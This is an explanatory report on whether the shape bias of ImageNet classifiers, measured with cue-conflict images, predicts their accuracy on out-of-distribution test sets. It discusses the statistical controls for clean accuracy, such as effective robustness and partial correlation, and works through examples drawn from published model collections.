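# Does shape bias predict out-of-distribution accuracy? The evidence from large collections of image classifiers

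## What shape bias is and why it was expected to predict robustness

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "black swan". Researchers train many classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labeled photographs in 1,000 classes, and then test them on a validation set of 50,000 other ImageNet photographs. A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of validation images it classifies correctly. A classifier with high clean accuracy can still fail when someone adds noise to the photographs or replaces them with sketches, even if a person would recognize the objects at once. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on pictures like these, which differ systematically from the training images.

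Two classifiers can have nearly the same clean accuracy and very different OOD accuracy. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, measured 48 versions of one network. Two of these got about 76% of the validation images right, but on artificially corrupted copies of the same images one scored 41% and the other 60%. One possible explanation for such differences is the kind of visual evidence a classifier uses. It can use an object's shape, meaning the contours that describe its form, and its surface texture, such as fur or wrinkled skin. A classifier that relies more on shape might do better on unfamiliar images.

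The term "shape bias" comes from research on children. From about the age of two, children extend a newly learned name to objects of the same shape, and not to objects that share only size, color or texture (described in Tartaglini, Vong and Lake, 2022, *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*). In work on classifiers, the term has a narrower meaning, based on one test.

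### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues designed that test in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018, usually cited as 2019, the year it appeared at a conference). At the time, a common view held that convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the dominant type of image classifier, build up shapes layer by layer, from edges to parts such as wheels to whole cars. But studies had found that CNNs could still classify pictures with scrambled shapes and did poorly on sketches, which keep an object's shape but lack its texture. The sketch results are ambiguous, though, because they could reflect how different sketches look from the photographs a network was trained on, whichever cue it normally uses.

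Geirhos and colleagues therefore made cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. They made one from a photograph of a cat and a close-up of elephant skin using style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another while leaving the first picture's contours roughly in place. People still see a cat in the result. A standard ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer CNN, gave "tabby cat" a probability of 71% on the plain photograph. On the combined image, its top class was "Indian elephant", at 64%, and no cat appeared among its top three.

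The full test has 1,280 images, built from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures. The images cover 16 everyday categories, including bear, bottle, car, clock and truck, and every pairing of a shape category with a texture category occurs five times. The shape bias calculation excludes the 80 images in which both cues come from the same category, because those cues don't conflict, leaving 1,200. The researchers used only source pictures that four standard networks all classified correctly. Otherwise, a network might fail to classify an image with elephant skin as "elephant" only because it could not recognize the skin.

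An ImageNet classifier produces probabilities for 1,000 classes, many of them very fine, such as individual dog breeds, while the test requires a choice among 16 categories. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) explains the conversion. Of the 1,000 classes, 227 belong to one of the 16 categories, and the other 773 are ignored. Each category's score is the average probability of its member classes, so the score for "elephant" is the mean of the scores for "Indian elephant" and "African elephant". The category with the highest score is the network's answer. If the probabilities were summed instead, "dog" would have a large advantage over "elephant" just because it has more member classes. Averaging is also the correct way to combine the probabilities if one treats all 16 categories as equally likely beforehand.

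Each answer matches the shape category, the texture category or neither. The score uses only the answers that match one of the two cues:

**shape bias = shape decisions / (shape decisions + texture decisions)**

Suppose a network assigns 168 of the 1,200 images to their shape category, 632 to their texture category and 400 to something else. Its shape bias is 168 / (168 + 632), or 0.21, which leaves out the 400 other answers. A network with 21 shape decisions, 79 texture decisions and 1,100 other answers would also score 0.21. Shape bias therefore measures a network's preference between the two cues, not its skill at using either, which is one reason the test later drew criticism.

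Ten people took the same test, seeing each image for a fraction of a second and clicking on the object they saw. Of their answers that matched either cue, 95.9% matched the shape, and about 96% has since served as the human reference value. Another ten people, told to ignore shape and choose the texture, still showed a substantial shape bias. The standard ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 22.1% in the original study and 21% when Gavrikov and Keuper measured it again. The other three networks in the original comparison also chose texture more often than shape, with shape biases of 17.2% for VGG-16, 31.2% for GoogLeNet and 42.9% for AlexNet, the oldest of the four.

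### The 2019 claim

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that networks rely on texture because it is enough to classify ImageNet images. They pointed to BagNets, which are designed to use only small patches of an image. A BagNet limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels still had the correct class among its five best guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet images. If small patches of texture are enough to do this well, training does little to make a network learn the shapes of whole objects.

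To change that, they built Stylized-ImageNet. They replaced the texture of every ImageNet picture with the style of a painting chosen at random from 79,434, and kept the original label. A cat might now have any painter's brushwork, so its texture no longer helps to identify it, but its outline mostly survives. The same kind of BagNet, trained and tested on these pictures, had the correct class among its five best guesses only 10.0% of the time, compared with 79.0% for a full ResNet-50. This is good evidence that stylization removed most of the useful local texture. The researchers used a different style-transfer algorithm from the one behind the cue-conflict images, so that the results would not depend on a single method of stylization.

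Training a ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet raised its shape bias from 22% to 81%. The researchers trained a second version on stylized and ordinary images together. A third version, which they named Shape-ResNet, had the same mixed training and was then fine-tuned (trained further) on ordinary images alone.

They then tested all four on ImageNet-C, which consists of validation images with added corruptions such as noise, blur, fog and heavy JPEG compression. The usual ImageNet-C score is an error averaged over 15 types of corruption and scaled so that AlexNet scores 100. In the table below, the accuracies and errors come from Geirhos and colleagues, and the shape-bias values from Gavrikov and Keuper, who later measured the published networks.

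| Training of the ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 0.21 | 76.1 | 76.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet only | 0.81 | 60.2 | 77.3 |
| Both together | 0.35 | 74.6 | 69.3 |
| Both together, then fine-tuning on ordinary ImageNet (Shape-ResNet) | 0.20 | 76.7 | 73.8 |

Geirhos and colleagues concluded that networks with a higher shape bias are inherently more robust to many image distortions. Their results from training on a mix of stylized and ordinary images partly support this. The mixed training lowered the corruption error from 76.7 to 69.3 and helped with 13 of the 15 corruptions, none of which had appeared in training. On a separate set of distortions, including noise, reduced contrast and filtering, the network trained only on stylized images beat the one trained on ordinary images in nearly all cases and came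 close to human performance.

But the results in the table don't fit the claim neatly. The network with by far the highest shape bias, 0.81, did slightly worse on ImageNet-C than the ordinary network. It improved on noise (its error on Gaussian noise fell from 79.8 to 71.2) but lost about as much on other corruptions, such as defocus blur, where its error rose from 74.7 to 88.8. The network with the lowest overall error has a shape bias of only 0.35. Shape-ResNet, despite its name, has no more shape bias than the ordinary network, but it does better on both clean and corrupted images. Stylized training seems to have helped, but among these four networks the improvement does not consistently increase with shape bias.

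The 0.81 network did, however, keep a larger share of its clean accuracy, which was much lower to begin with. By Gavrikov and Keuper's figures, it classified 39.8% of the corrupted images correctly, which is 66% of its clean accuracy, while the ordinary network kept 54%. The 0.81 network is therefore the more robust of the two if robustness means the share of accuracy kept, but not if it means absolute accuracy on corrupted images.

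Geirhos and colleagues also argued that texture should be fragile, because noise, rain and snow easily disturb local texture while an object's shape stays relatively stable. When the fine detail changes, a network that uses shape therefore still has usable evidence, unlike one that depends on texture. Human vision seemed to fit this argument, since people rely on shape and cope well with distorted images. The researchers offered this reliance on shape as a simple explanation of why people cope so well.

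The argument is plausible, but the results on blurred images don't fit it well. Blur removes fine texture and leaves an object's coarse outline, so a shape-based network should do especially well on blurred images. The network trained on stylized images did worse on them than the ordinary one. Geirhos and colleagues suggested that the paintings had put too much fine detail into the training images and that the network had come to depend on sharp edges. If so, a network can score high on shape bias while relying on shape information that is easy to destroy. The comparison with people is also weaker than it looks, since human vision differs from a CNN in many ways besides its use of shape.

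### Correlation, added prediction and cause

"Shape bias predicts robustness" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them may say little about the others.

The weakest reading of the claim is that, within some collection of trained models, those with higher shape bias tend to have higher OOD accuracy. This correlation is easy to check, but it depends on the models and test sets used. A different mix of models may change the correlation or even reverse its sign.

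A more demanding reading is that shape bias improves on predictions made from clean accuracy alone. Those predictions are often quite good. Across the 48 networks that Gavrikov and Keuper compared, clean accuracy had an average rank correlation of 0.79 with accuracy on their other test sets, excluding Stylized-ImageNet and a test with adversarial attacks, which are small perturbations chosen to cause errors. (A rank correlation compares two orderings of the models and runs from -1 to 1.) If better network designs raise both clean accuracy and shape bias, shape bias will correlate with OOD accuracy even if it adds no information. This is plausible because Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that a network's architecture has a small but significant effect on its texture bias. The relevant test is therefore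 whether, among models with equal clean accuracy, the more shape-biased ones do better on unfamiliar images. Differences in clean accuracy could also hide a real benefit from shape, since training on stylized images alone lowered clean accuracy by 16 points.

The strongest reading is the causal one, that raising a model's shape bias while holding everything else fixed will raise its OOD accuracy. Comparing finished models cannot establish this, because a confounder such as the training data may affect both shape bias and accuracy. The 2019 experiment was an intervention, but on the training images and not on shape bias alone. Stylization also exposes a network to a wide variety of surface appearances, which might by itself produce tolerance to noise. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues raised this alternative, with shape bias as a by-product, in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network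 robustness to common corruptions?* (2021), before running their own stylization experiments. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) likewise describes the step from more shape bias to more robustness as "only a hypothesis".

Someone choosing between trained models could use shape bias to predict robustness without knowing why the two are related. But designing a training method to raise shape bias relies on the further assumption that raising it makes models more robust.

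### The test sets

Studies of this question draw on the same pool of test sets. Some have synthetic shifts, made by processing existing images, while others have natural shifts, which come from collecting different images. Whether the images keep their usual textures matters as much for this topic as whether the shift is synthetic or natural.

| Test set | What it contains | Type of shift | Usual texture removed or replaced? |
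|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 photographs, collected a decade later by the original procedure | Natural | No |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 photographs from 200 classes that ImageNet models find hard | Natural | No |
| ImageNet-C | Validation images with 15 types of corruption (19 in the extended version), at five strengths | Synthetic | No, though many corruptions degrade it |
| ImageNet-C-bar | Validation images with 10 further corruptions, chosen to look different from those in ImageNet-C | Synthetic | No, though many corruptions degrade it |
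| ImageNet-R | 30,000 cartoons, paintings, toys and other renditions from 200 classes | Natural | **Yes**, for the most part |
| ImageNet-Sketch | More than 50,000 sketches from all 1,000 classes | Natural | **Yes** |
| Stylized-ImageNet | Validation images repainted in the style of paintings | Synthetic | **Yes** |
| Edge images | 160 object photographs reduced to lines by an edge detector | Synthetic | **Yes** |
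| Silhouette images | The same 160 objects, filled in black on white | Synthetic | **Yes** |

A model that depends on ordinary textures loses its main evidence on the sets marked "yes", so some link between shape bias and accuracy should appear there almost by construction. Gavrikov and Keuper make the same point about renditions, sketches and stylized images, and their measurements of the 2019 networks illustrate it. The ResNet-50 trained only on Stylized-ImageNet beat the ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet-Sketch (30.1% against 24.1%) and ImageNet-R (40.2% against 36.2%), despite its much lower clean accuracy. The ranking reversed on the new photographs of ImageNet-V2, where the Stylized-ImageNet network scored 48.6% against 63.1%.

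Averaging accuracy over many test sets can hide whether a link with shape bias comes from sets built by removing texture. Geirhos and colleagues (2021) averaged OOD accuracy over 17 sets. Twelve apply graded distortions such as noise, rotation or low contrast. The other five are sketches, stylized images, edge images, silhouettes and cue-conflict images, so the average includes the images that define shape bias. A link on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-C-bar or the two sets of natural photographs would be more informative, because those sets were not built by removing texture.

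Of the two photographic sets, ImageNet-V2 is so close to the original ImageNet that Gavrikov and Keuper count it as in-distribution. The other, ImageNet-A, is extremely hard for the standard ResNet-50 in particular, which gets 0.03% of it right, while a nearly identical network trained separately on the same ordinary images gets 1.85%. Almost any other model, whatever its shape bias, will therefore look like an improvement on ImageNet-A when the standard ResNet-50 is the baseline.

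## How to test a predictor of robustness across many models

Shape bias is useful as a predictor only if it improves on predictions from clean accuracy, which anyone testing a classifier already knows. On some test sets, clean accuracy predicts so well that shape bias can add almost nothing. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models, including 78 standard models, which were trained on ImageNet alone without any technique to make them robust. For the standard models, a straight line relating clean accuracy to ImageNet-V2 accuracy had an r² (the share of the variation between models that the line accounts for) of 1.00 after rounding. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in varied scenes, r² was 0.95.

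*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended this to more than 3,000 trained models and several other tasks, and its title has become the name of the pattern. Many of its experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images in ten classes. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved its clean and OOD accuracy together along one line. Even old methods such as nearest neighbors, which label an image by its resemblance to stored examples, fell on the same line as neural networks. Models usually lose accuracy on the new images, by an amount that can be predicted from their clean accuracy.

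The lines are straight only when both accuracies are plotted on a nonlinear scale. Taori and colleagues used the logit, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the accuracy. Miller and colleagues used the probit, Φ⁻¹(p), which is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. On either scale, the distance from 98% to 99% is larger than the distance from 50% to 51%.

### Why a line appears, and where it fails

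Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of the pattern. Images of two classes form two clouds of points in a space with d dimensions, with random scatter of size σ around each class average. The shift multiplies the averages by α and the scatter by γ, and it also moves the averages by an amount β in a random direction. For a linear classifier that has learned only from the original data, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

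**|Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) − (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(clean accuracy)| ≤ (β/γσ) · √(2 log(2/δ) / d)**

The right-hand side shrinks as d grows, so in a space with many dimensions all such classifiers lie close to one line with slope α/γ. This happens because a random direction in such a space barely overlaps with the direction any given classifier uses to separate the classes.

The proof requires the direction of the shift to be independent of the classifiers. Replacing an object's texture violates this requirement because it hurts texture-based classifiers most. If the theoretical model is a fair guide, differences in shape bias could move classifiers off the line on sketches and renditions, but there is little reason to expect this on new photographs like those in ImageNet-V2.

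Some shifts produce no clear line. When Miller and colleagues added Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images, r² was only 0.44, but it rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same statistical structure as the images. On Camelyon17, where the task is to find tumors in tissue samples from a new hospital, models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new one. Taori and colleagues found a bent line on ImageNet-A, where models with lower clean accuracy than a ResNet-50 scored close to chance and models above that point improved steeply. The line bends because the set consists of images that a ResNet-50 got wrong.

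More recent work suggests that a good linear fit across a whole test set can also hide failures on part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched OOD test sets for images on which models with higher clean accuracy do worse. They used separate groups of models to find the images and to check the result. For chest X-rays, the correlation between clean and OOD accuracy was 0.86 on the full test set but −0.60 on a selection of 55,000 images, more than 70% of the set. The correlation stayed positive on random selections. For sketches, the largest selection with a clearly negative correlation had only 250 of the 3,929 images.

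A spurious correlation, a cue that works in the training data but misleads elsewhere, could explain such reversals. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that a test set can reliably reveal dependence on spurious cues only if clean and OOD accuracy are not strongly positively correlated on it. *ODP-Bench* (2025), which compares algorithms for predicting OOD performance, found that these predictors also fail where strong spurious correlations define the groups in the data.

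If texture is such a cue, ImageNet-V2 is a poor test of whether shape bias helps. In Miller and colleagues' sample of 219 models, clean accuracy explained all but 0.4% of the variation in ImageNet-V2 accuracy. Finding that shape bias adds almost nothing on that set would be weak evidence about its value on sketches.

### How clean accuracy can produce a correlation

Suppose that shape bias has a correlation of 0.45 with clean accuracy in some collection of models, similar to a value from an early survey of different architectures. Suppose also that clean accuracy has a correlation of 0.9 with OOD accuracy. If shape bias adds no information about OOD accuracy beyond what clean accuracy provides, its expected correlation with OOD accuracy is 0.45 × 0.9, or about 0.41. A researcher who looked only at this number might report a moderate link between shape bias and robustness.

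When the other two correlations are 0.45 and 0.9, the correlation between shape bias and OOD accuracy must lie between about 0.02 and 0.79, so it will be positive whatever shape bias contributes. An observed value of 0.20 would even count against shape bias, because clean accuracy alone predicts a higher correlation.

Differences in clean accuracy may have inflated correlations in research on video. An earlier study found correlations near 0.95 between accuracy on images with altered colors and the ability to classify neighboring video frames consistently. In their own collection, Taori and colleagues found correlations of only 0.1 to 0.5 after correcting for clean accuracy. They suggest that more accurate models do better on both tests, though the two groups also prepared their videos differently. One network in the collection was trained on images with altered color saturation. It lost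 only 1% of accuracy on such images, compared with 12% for an ordinary network, but on video it lost 18%, close to the ordinary network's 19%.

### Three ways to control for clean accuracy

The simplest correction is to divide:

**relative robustness = OOD accuracy / clean accuracy**

Dividing a model's OOD accuracy by its clean accuracy gives the share of its accuracy that it keeps. This is a fair correction for clean accuracy if the two are normally proportional, so that a model with half the clean accuracy has half the OOD accuracy. The observed relationship generally isn't proportional. By Gavrikov and Keuper's figures, the standard ResNet-50 keeps 82.9% of its accuracy on ImageNet-V2, while the same architecture with a newer training recipe and a clean accuracy of 80.3% keeps 86.6%. Where the ratio tends to rise with clean accuracy, dividing doesn't fully remove the influence of clean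 accuracy.

Taori and colleagues proposed effective robustness, which compares each model with a fitted baseline:

**effective robustness = OOD accuracy − β(clean accuracy)**

A model's effective robustness is its OOD accuracy minus β(x), the OOD accuracy expected of a standard model with the same clean accuracy x. β(x) comes from a straight line fitted to the standard models on the logit scale, logit β(x) = a + b · logit(x), with the prediction converted back to an ordinary accuracy. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero, and one that scores 3 percentage points more than expected has an effective robustness of 3.

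This avoids the assumption of proportionality, but the answer now depends on which models the baseline is fitted to and how well the line fits across the whole range of accuracies. A single line would fit ImageNet-A poorly, so Taori and colleagues fitted a baseline with two linear pieces. Clean and out-of-distribution accuracy also have to be measured on the same classes, so for ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A they recalculated clean accuracy on the 200 classes that each set covers.

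The two measures can rank the same two networks differently. The ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues trained only on stylized images keeps 80.8% of its ImageNet accuracy on ImageNet-V2, less than the standard network's 82.9%, but its effective robustness is higher, at +1.40 points compared with −0.77. That 2.17-point advantage is not large, since GoogLeNet (+1.01) and EfficientNet-B0 (−0.79) differ by 1.80 points with no special training for robustness.

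A network with high effective robustness is not necessarily useful. The stylized network, for example, is still far less accurate on ImageNet-V2 than the standard one. To catch such cases, Taori and colleagues also report the difference in OOD accuracy between a network with a robustness technique and the same network without it.

Confusingly, they call this difference "relative robustness". *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) uses "effective robustness" for the ratio of OOD to clean accuracy, while noting that Taori and colleagues define the term differently. Comparing results across papers therefore requires checking the formula as well as the name. The 2026 paper also compares models at equal clean accuracy, using checkpoints from different points in training. This needs no fitted baseline, but the networks being compared may be at different stages of training.

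Partial correlation gives one number for a whole collection of models. If S is shape bias, O is OOD accuracy and C is clean accuracy, then

**r(S,O | C) = [r(S,O) − r(S,C) · r(C,O)] / √{[1 − r(S,C)²] · [1 − r(C,O)²]}**

The numerator of the partial correlation is the observed correlation minus the part that clean accuracy alone would produce. In the earlier illustration, the partial correlation is zero when the observed correlation is 0.405, +0.50 when it is 0.60, and −0.53 when it is 0.20.

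One can compute the partial correlation by using straight lines to predict shape bias and OOD accuracy separately from clean accuracy, then correlating the errors of the two predictions. The method therefore works well only if both relations are linear and the same lines fit every kind of model in the collection. Using ranks instead of the original values makes the result independent of scale, but the relations between the ranks still have to be roughly linear. Partial correlation also becomes unstable when shape bias and clean accuracy are almost perfectly correlated, because the errors in predicting shape bias are then tiny and noise can dominate them.

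All of these corrections compare models at equal clean accuracy, which helps show whether shape bias adds to a prediction. They can mislead someone deciding whether to raise shape bias, because the training that raises it may also lower clean accuracy, as training on stylized images alone did, and the corrections leave out that loss.

### A worked example with five networks

The choice of correction can reverse a result. The networks in Gavrikov and Keuper's collection are all ResNet-50s, and five of them learned by adversarial training, that is, from images altered by adversarial perturbations. The five differ in their l-infinity budget, the most a perturbation may change any pixel value. The first four columns below come from Gavrikov and Keuper's published tables. The last column and the correlations that follow were calculated for this report.

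| Perturbation budget | Shape bias | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-R accuracy (%) | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 73.74 | 39.39 | 0.534 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 72.04 | 40.96 | 0.569 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 69.09 | 39.33 | 0.569 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 63.87 | 38.92 | 0.609 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 54.53 | 34.84 | 0.639 |

Shape bias has a rank correlation of −0.9 with ImageNet-R accuracy but +1.0 with relative robustness, the ratio of ImageNet-R accuracy to clean accuracy. The second and third ratios look equal in the table, but the third is slightly higher before rounding. From the smallest budget to the largest, clean accuracy falls by 26% of its value and ImageNet-R accuracy by 12%, so the ratio rises.

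Partial correlation doesn't settle the matter. The partial rank correlation is undefined (zero divided by zero) because the networks' order by clean accuracy is the exact reverse of their order by shape bias. The partial correlation calculated from the values instead of the ranks is +0.76. But with five networks, a value at least that far from zero would occur by chance about 24% of the time, even assuming, as is usual, that the networks are independent.

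Calculating effective robustness would require a baseline from standard models, with clean accuracy measured on the 200 classes in ImageNet-R. Gavrikov and Keuper's clean accuracies are for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the ratios in the table also compare slightly different tasks.

On ImageNet-V2, accuracy and relative robustness agree for the same five networks. Accuracy falls at every step, from 61.4% to 41.9%, as does relative robustness, from 0.832 to 0.768, and both have a rank correlation of −1.0 with shape bias. The reversal on ImageNet-R is consistent with these networks losing less accuracy when the usual textures are missing, but it doesn't show that shape is the reason, since a larger perturbation budget may also change many other things about a network.

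The −0.9 is more relevant to someone who needs a classifier for renditions, and the best of the five networks for that purpose has a shape bias of 0.45. The +1.0 is relevant to how much of its accuracy each network keeps. If a study reports only one of these numbers, the same five networks could look like evidence for or against shape bias, depending on which number it reports.

### Confounding by training data and architecture

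Two models with the same clean accuracy can differ in their training data. Taori and colleagues found that training on larger and more diverse datasets was the only approach that improved robustness to several natural shifts. On ImageNet-R, one model with extra training data scored 29.1 points above the baseline. Taori and colleagues point out that the extra images may have included renditions, which would make the test less unfamiliar to that model than it seemed. If such data also raises shape bias, a collection that includes models trained with and without it will show a link between shape bias and OOD accuracy even if neither affects the other.

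A test should record which dataset each model learned from, as well as the number of images. On ImageNet-V2, several networks trained on a billion Instagram images had an effective robustness of about 1.5 points, but a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images from a Google collection had −0.23. A test also sometimes needs separate baselines for models with different training data. Miller and colleagues found that, on photographs from wildlife cameras, networks first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from those trained only on wildlife pictures. With a single baseline, the gap between the lines would look like a difference in robustness, and any property more common in one group would appear to predict it.

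Architecture can also be a confounder. Gavrikov and Keuper removed it by testing only one architecture and excluding models trained on external data, but their results may not hold for other architectures. Including many architectures doesn't guarantee much variety, though. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, argue that different architectures can behave similarly, and that earlier studies missed some negative relations between clean and OOD accuracy because their models covered too little of the possible range.

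### Related models

Significance tests usually treat each model as separate evidence, but many models in public collections are closely related. For example, 15 of Gavrikov and Keuper's 48 networks come from one series whose training settings differ only in the perturbations.

The worked example shows how misleading this can be. A permutation test calculates how often a random reordering of the networks would produce a correlation at least as strong as the observed one. Five networks have 120 possible orders, and only two give a rank correlation of +1.0 or −1.0, so the p-value is 2/120, or about 0.017. The link between shape bias and relative robustness is therefore significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

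But the five networks share one training method and differ only in their perturbation budget. Any two properties that rise or fall steadily with the budget will have a rank correlation of +1.0 or −1.0, even if they are otherwise unrelated. Adding networks with budgets of 3 and 6 would probably lower the p-value further while providing almost no new evidence about shape. It would be more informative to find the same relation in several unrelated families of models, or to check that it holds when each family is left out in turn.

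### Curves and mixed groups

A correlation coefficient can also hide a relation that changes direction. The same adversarial series includes ten networks whose budget limits the overall size of the perturbation (the l2 norm) instead of the change to each pixel. Their accuracy on ImageNet-R rises from 35.8% to 39.0% as shape bias increases from 0.21 to 0.48, then drops to 33.1% at a shape bias of 0.69. The rank correlation across all ten, again calculated here from the published tables, is only about 0.2, which could easily be mistaken for a weak upward trend, whereas a plot would show the peak in the middle.

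*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) found a similar bend in OOD detection, a related task that requires a model to recognize that an image is unlike its training data but not to classify it correctly. Across 56 models, detection improved with clean accuracy up to the level of a standard ResNet-50 (rank correlation 0.38), but above that level the relation was slightly negative (−0.08). A single correlation for all the models did not show this change. Most of the models below the ResNet-50 level were adversarially trained, so the bend may partly reflect a difference between two kinds of model rather than one continuous curve.

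Pooling different groups of models can hide a trend. Teney and colleagues trained ten networks on the Camelyon17 tissue images, varying only the random seed, then retrained the last layer of each many times, for between one and ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, the versions with higher accuracy on the hospitals seen in training did worse on the new one. When the researchers plotted all ten networks together and kept only the versions retrained for ten passes, the negative trend disappeared because the networks differed so much in overall OOD accuracy.

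The same thing can happen with shape bias. Three of Gavrikov and Keuper's networks were trained on images distorted in varied ways by AugMix, DeepAugment or both. Their shape biases are 0.30, 0.39 and 0.52, and their accuracies on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C rise in the same order, from 50.8% to 54.4% to 59.5%. Among the five adversarially trained networks in the worked example, ImageNet-C accuracy instead falls with each increase in shape bias, from 40.1% to 28.8%. The rank correlation is therefore +1.0 in the first group, −1.0 in the second and −0.69 across all eight networks. These eight were deliberately selected, so the −0.69 can't be generalized to other networks. With more networks of the first kind and fewer of the second, the pooled correlation could have been positive.

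## Early surveys of models with different architectures

Around 2021, researchers had a wider range of image classifiers to compare. Some were trained on hundreds of millions of images instead of ImageNet's 1.3 million. Others were vision transformers, which divide an image into square patches and can relate any patch to any other from the first layer. The early layers of a CNN combine only neighboring pixels, so it seemed plausible that transformers would make more use of an object's overall shape. Several groups measured shape bias across these models, but the largest survey did not include OOD accuracy, and the one with the most extensive OOD data did not compare it with shape bias.

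### Fifty-two models and ninety people

Geirhos and colleagues (2021) tested 52 models on the 17 OOD test sets and compared them with people, using 85,120 answers from 90 participants. Of these answers, 16,000 came from the 2019 experiments with cue-conflict, edge and silhouette images. Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and then a noise pattern that limited further processing.

| Group | Number of models | Training |
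|---|---|---|
| Standard CNNs | 24 | ImageNet with labels |
| Self-supervised CNNs | 8 | ImageNet without labels, then a final layer with labels |
| BiT-M (large ResNets) | 6 | 14 million images |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50s | 5 | ImageNet, with perturbation budgets from 0 to 5 |
| Vision transformers | 5 | ImageNet alone (three) or 14 million images (two) |
| SWSL (CNNs) | 2 | 940 million images |
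| Noisy Student (a CNN) | 1 | 300 million images, with labels generated by a model |
| CLIP (a vision transformer) | 1 | 400 million images with accompanying text |

Average OOD accuracy ranged from 40.1% for SqueezeNet, a very small CNN, to 82.9% for Noisy Student. The best models beat people on 12 of the 17 sets. People did better on sketches, silhouettes, edge images, cue-conflict images and blurred images. The first four lack the objects' usual textures, which suggests that people use shape better than the models do, but the best models beat people on stylized images, which also lack those textures.

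The size of the training set had the largest effect on OOD accuracy. A standard ResNet-50 scored 55.9%, while the SWSL version of the same architecture, trained on 940 million images, scored 67.7%. The smallest vision transformer trained on ImageNet alone scored 57.9%.

Geirhos and colleagues fitted a linear regression to the 52 OOD accuracies. They considered three predictors, each with two values: transformer or CNN, ImageNet or a larger dataset, and training with or without labels. The final regression accounts for 58% of the variation in accuracy. Dataset size had a strong effect (p = 5 × 10⁻⁹) and interacted with architecture (p = 0.017), but architecture had no significant main effect (p = 0.86).

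An interaction means that the effect of one factor depends on the other. Here, group averages of the published accuracies suggest that transformers had a clear advantage over CNNs only when trained on ImageNet alone. In that group, the three transformers average 64.8% and the 37 CNNs average 54.0%. Among models trained on larger datasets, the three transformers, including CLIP, average 70.3% and the nine CNNs average 69.7%. With only three transformers in each group, any conclusion about architecture is weakly supported.

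The main text of the paper does mention a significant main effect of transformers, which is easy to mistake for an effect on accuracy. It comes from a second regression, on error consistency with people. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, defined this measure as

**error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

Agreement is the share of images that two observers both get right or both get wrong. Two observers who are each right 95% of the time would agree on 90.5% of images by chance (0.95² + 0.05²), so the formula subtracts chance agreement. A model can therefore be very accurate and still make quite different mistakes from people. Neither regression includes shape bias as a predictor.

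### Shape bias and OOD accuracy in the same models

Geirhos and colleagues measured shape bias and plotted the results. The vision transformers had a higher shape bias than most standard CNNs. Strong adversarial training raised a model's shape bias above that of nearly all other models, but no model reached the human level.

Most of the self-supervised CNNs were about as texture-biased as ordinary ones. The exception was SimCLR, a method that trains a network to give similar representations to altered copies of one image. *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper on part of the same collection, reports that the three SimCLR versions chose texture in 58.3% to 61.2% of their shape-or-texture decisions. Inception-V3, an ordinary supervised CNN, did so in 60.7%.

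SimCLR was also unusually robust to noise and low contrast, but supervised networks trained with the same image alterations (random crops, color distortion and blur) were just as robust. Hermann and colleagues found that training with color distortion, noise and blur also reduces texture bias. The alterations could therefore have raised both shape bias and robustness without one causing the other, so SimCLR's robustness is not clear evidence for the 2019 claim.

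Geirhos and colleagues measured both shape bias and OOD accuracy but never correlated them. A rough comparison is possible for ten of their models. HyperAI's *Object Recognition On Shape Bias*, a web page that collects benchmark results, lists shape biases for nine of them. Its SimCLR values agree with the 2020 paper, and its values for AlexNet and the standard ResNet-50 are those of the 2019 study. The shape bias of the tenth model, Inception-V3, comes from the 2020 paper, and the OOD accuracies are those Geirhos and colleagues published in 2021.

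| Model | Shape bias (%) | OOD accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 79.9 | 70.8 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training with budget 5 | 69.5 | 50.1 |
| SWSL ResNeXt-101 | 49.8 | 69.8 |
| AlexNet | 42.9 | 43.4 |
| SimCLR, double width | 41.7 | 64.4 |
| SimCLR, quadruple width | 40.7 | 67.7 |
| Inception-V3 | 39.3 | 57.1 |
| SimCLR, normal width | 38.9 | 59.6 |
| SWSL ResNet-50 | 28.6 | 67.7 |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 22.1 | 55.9 |

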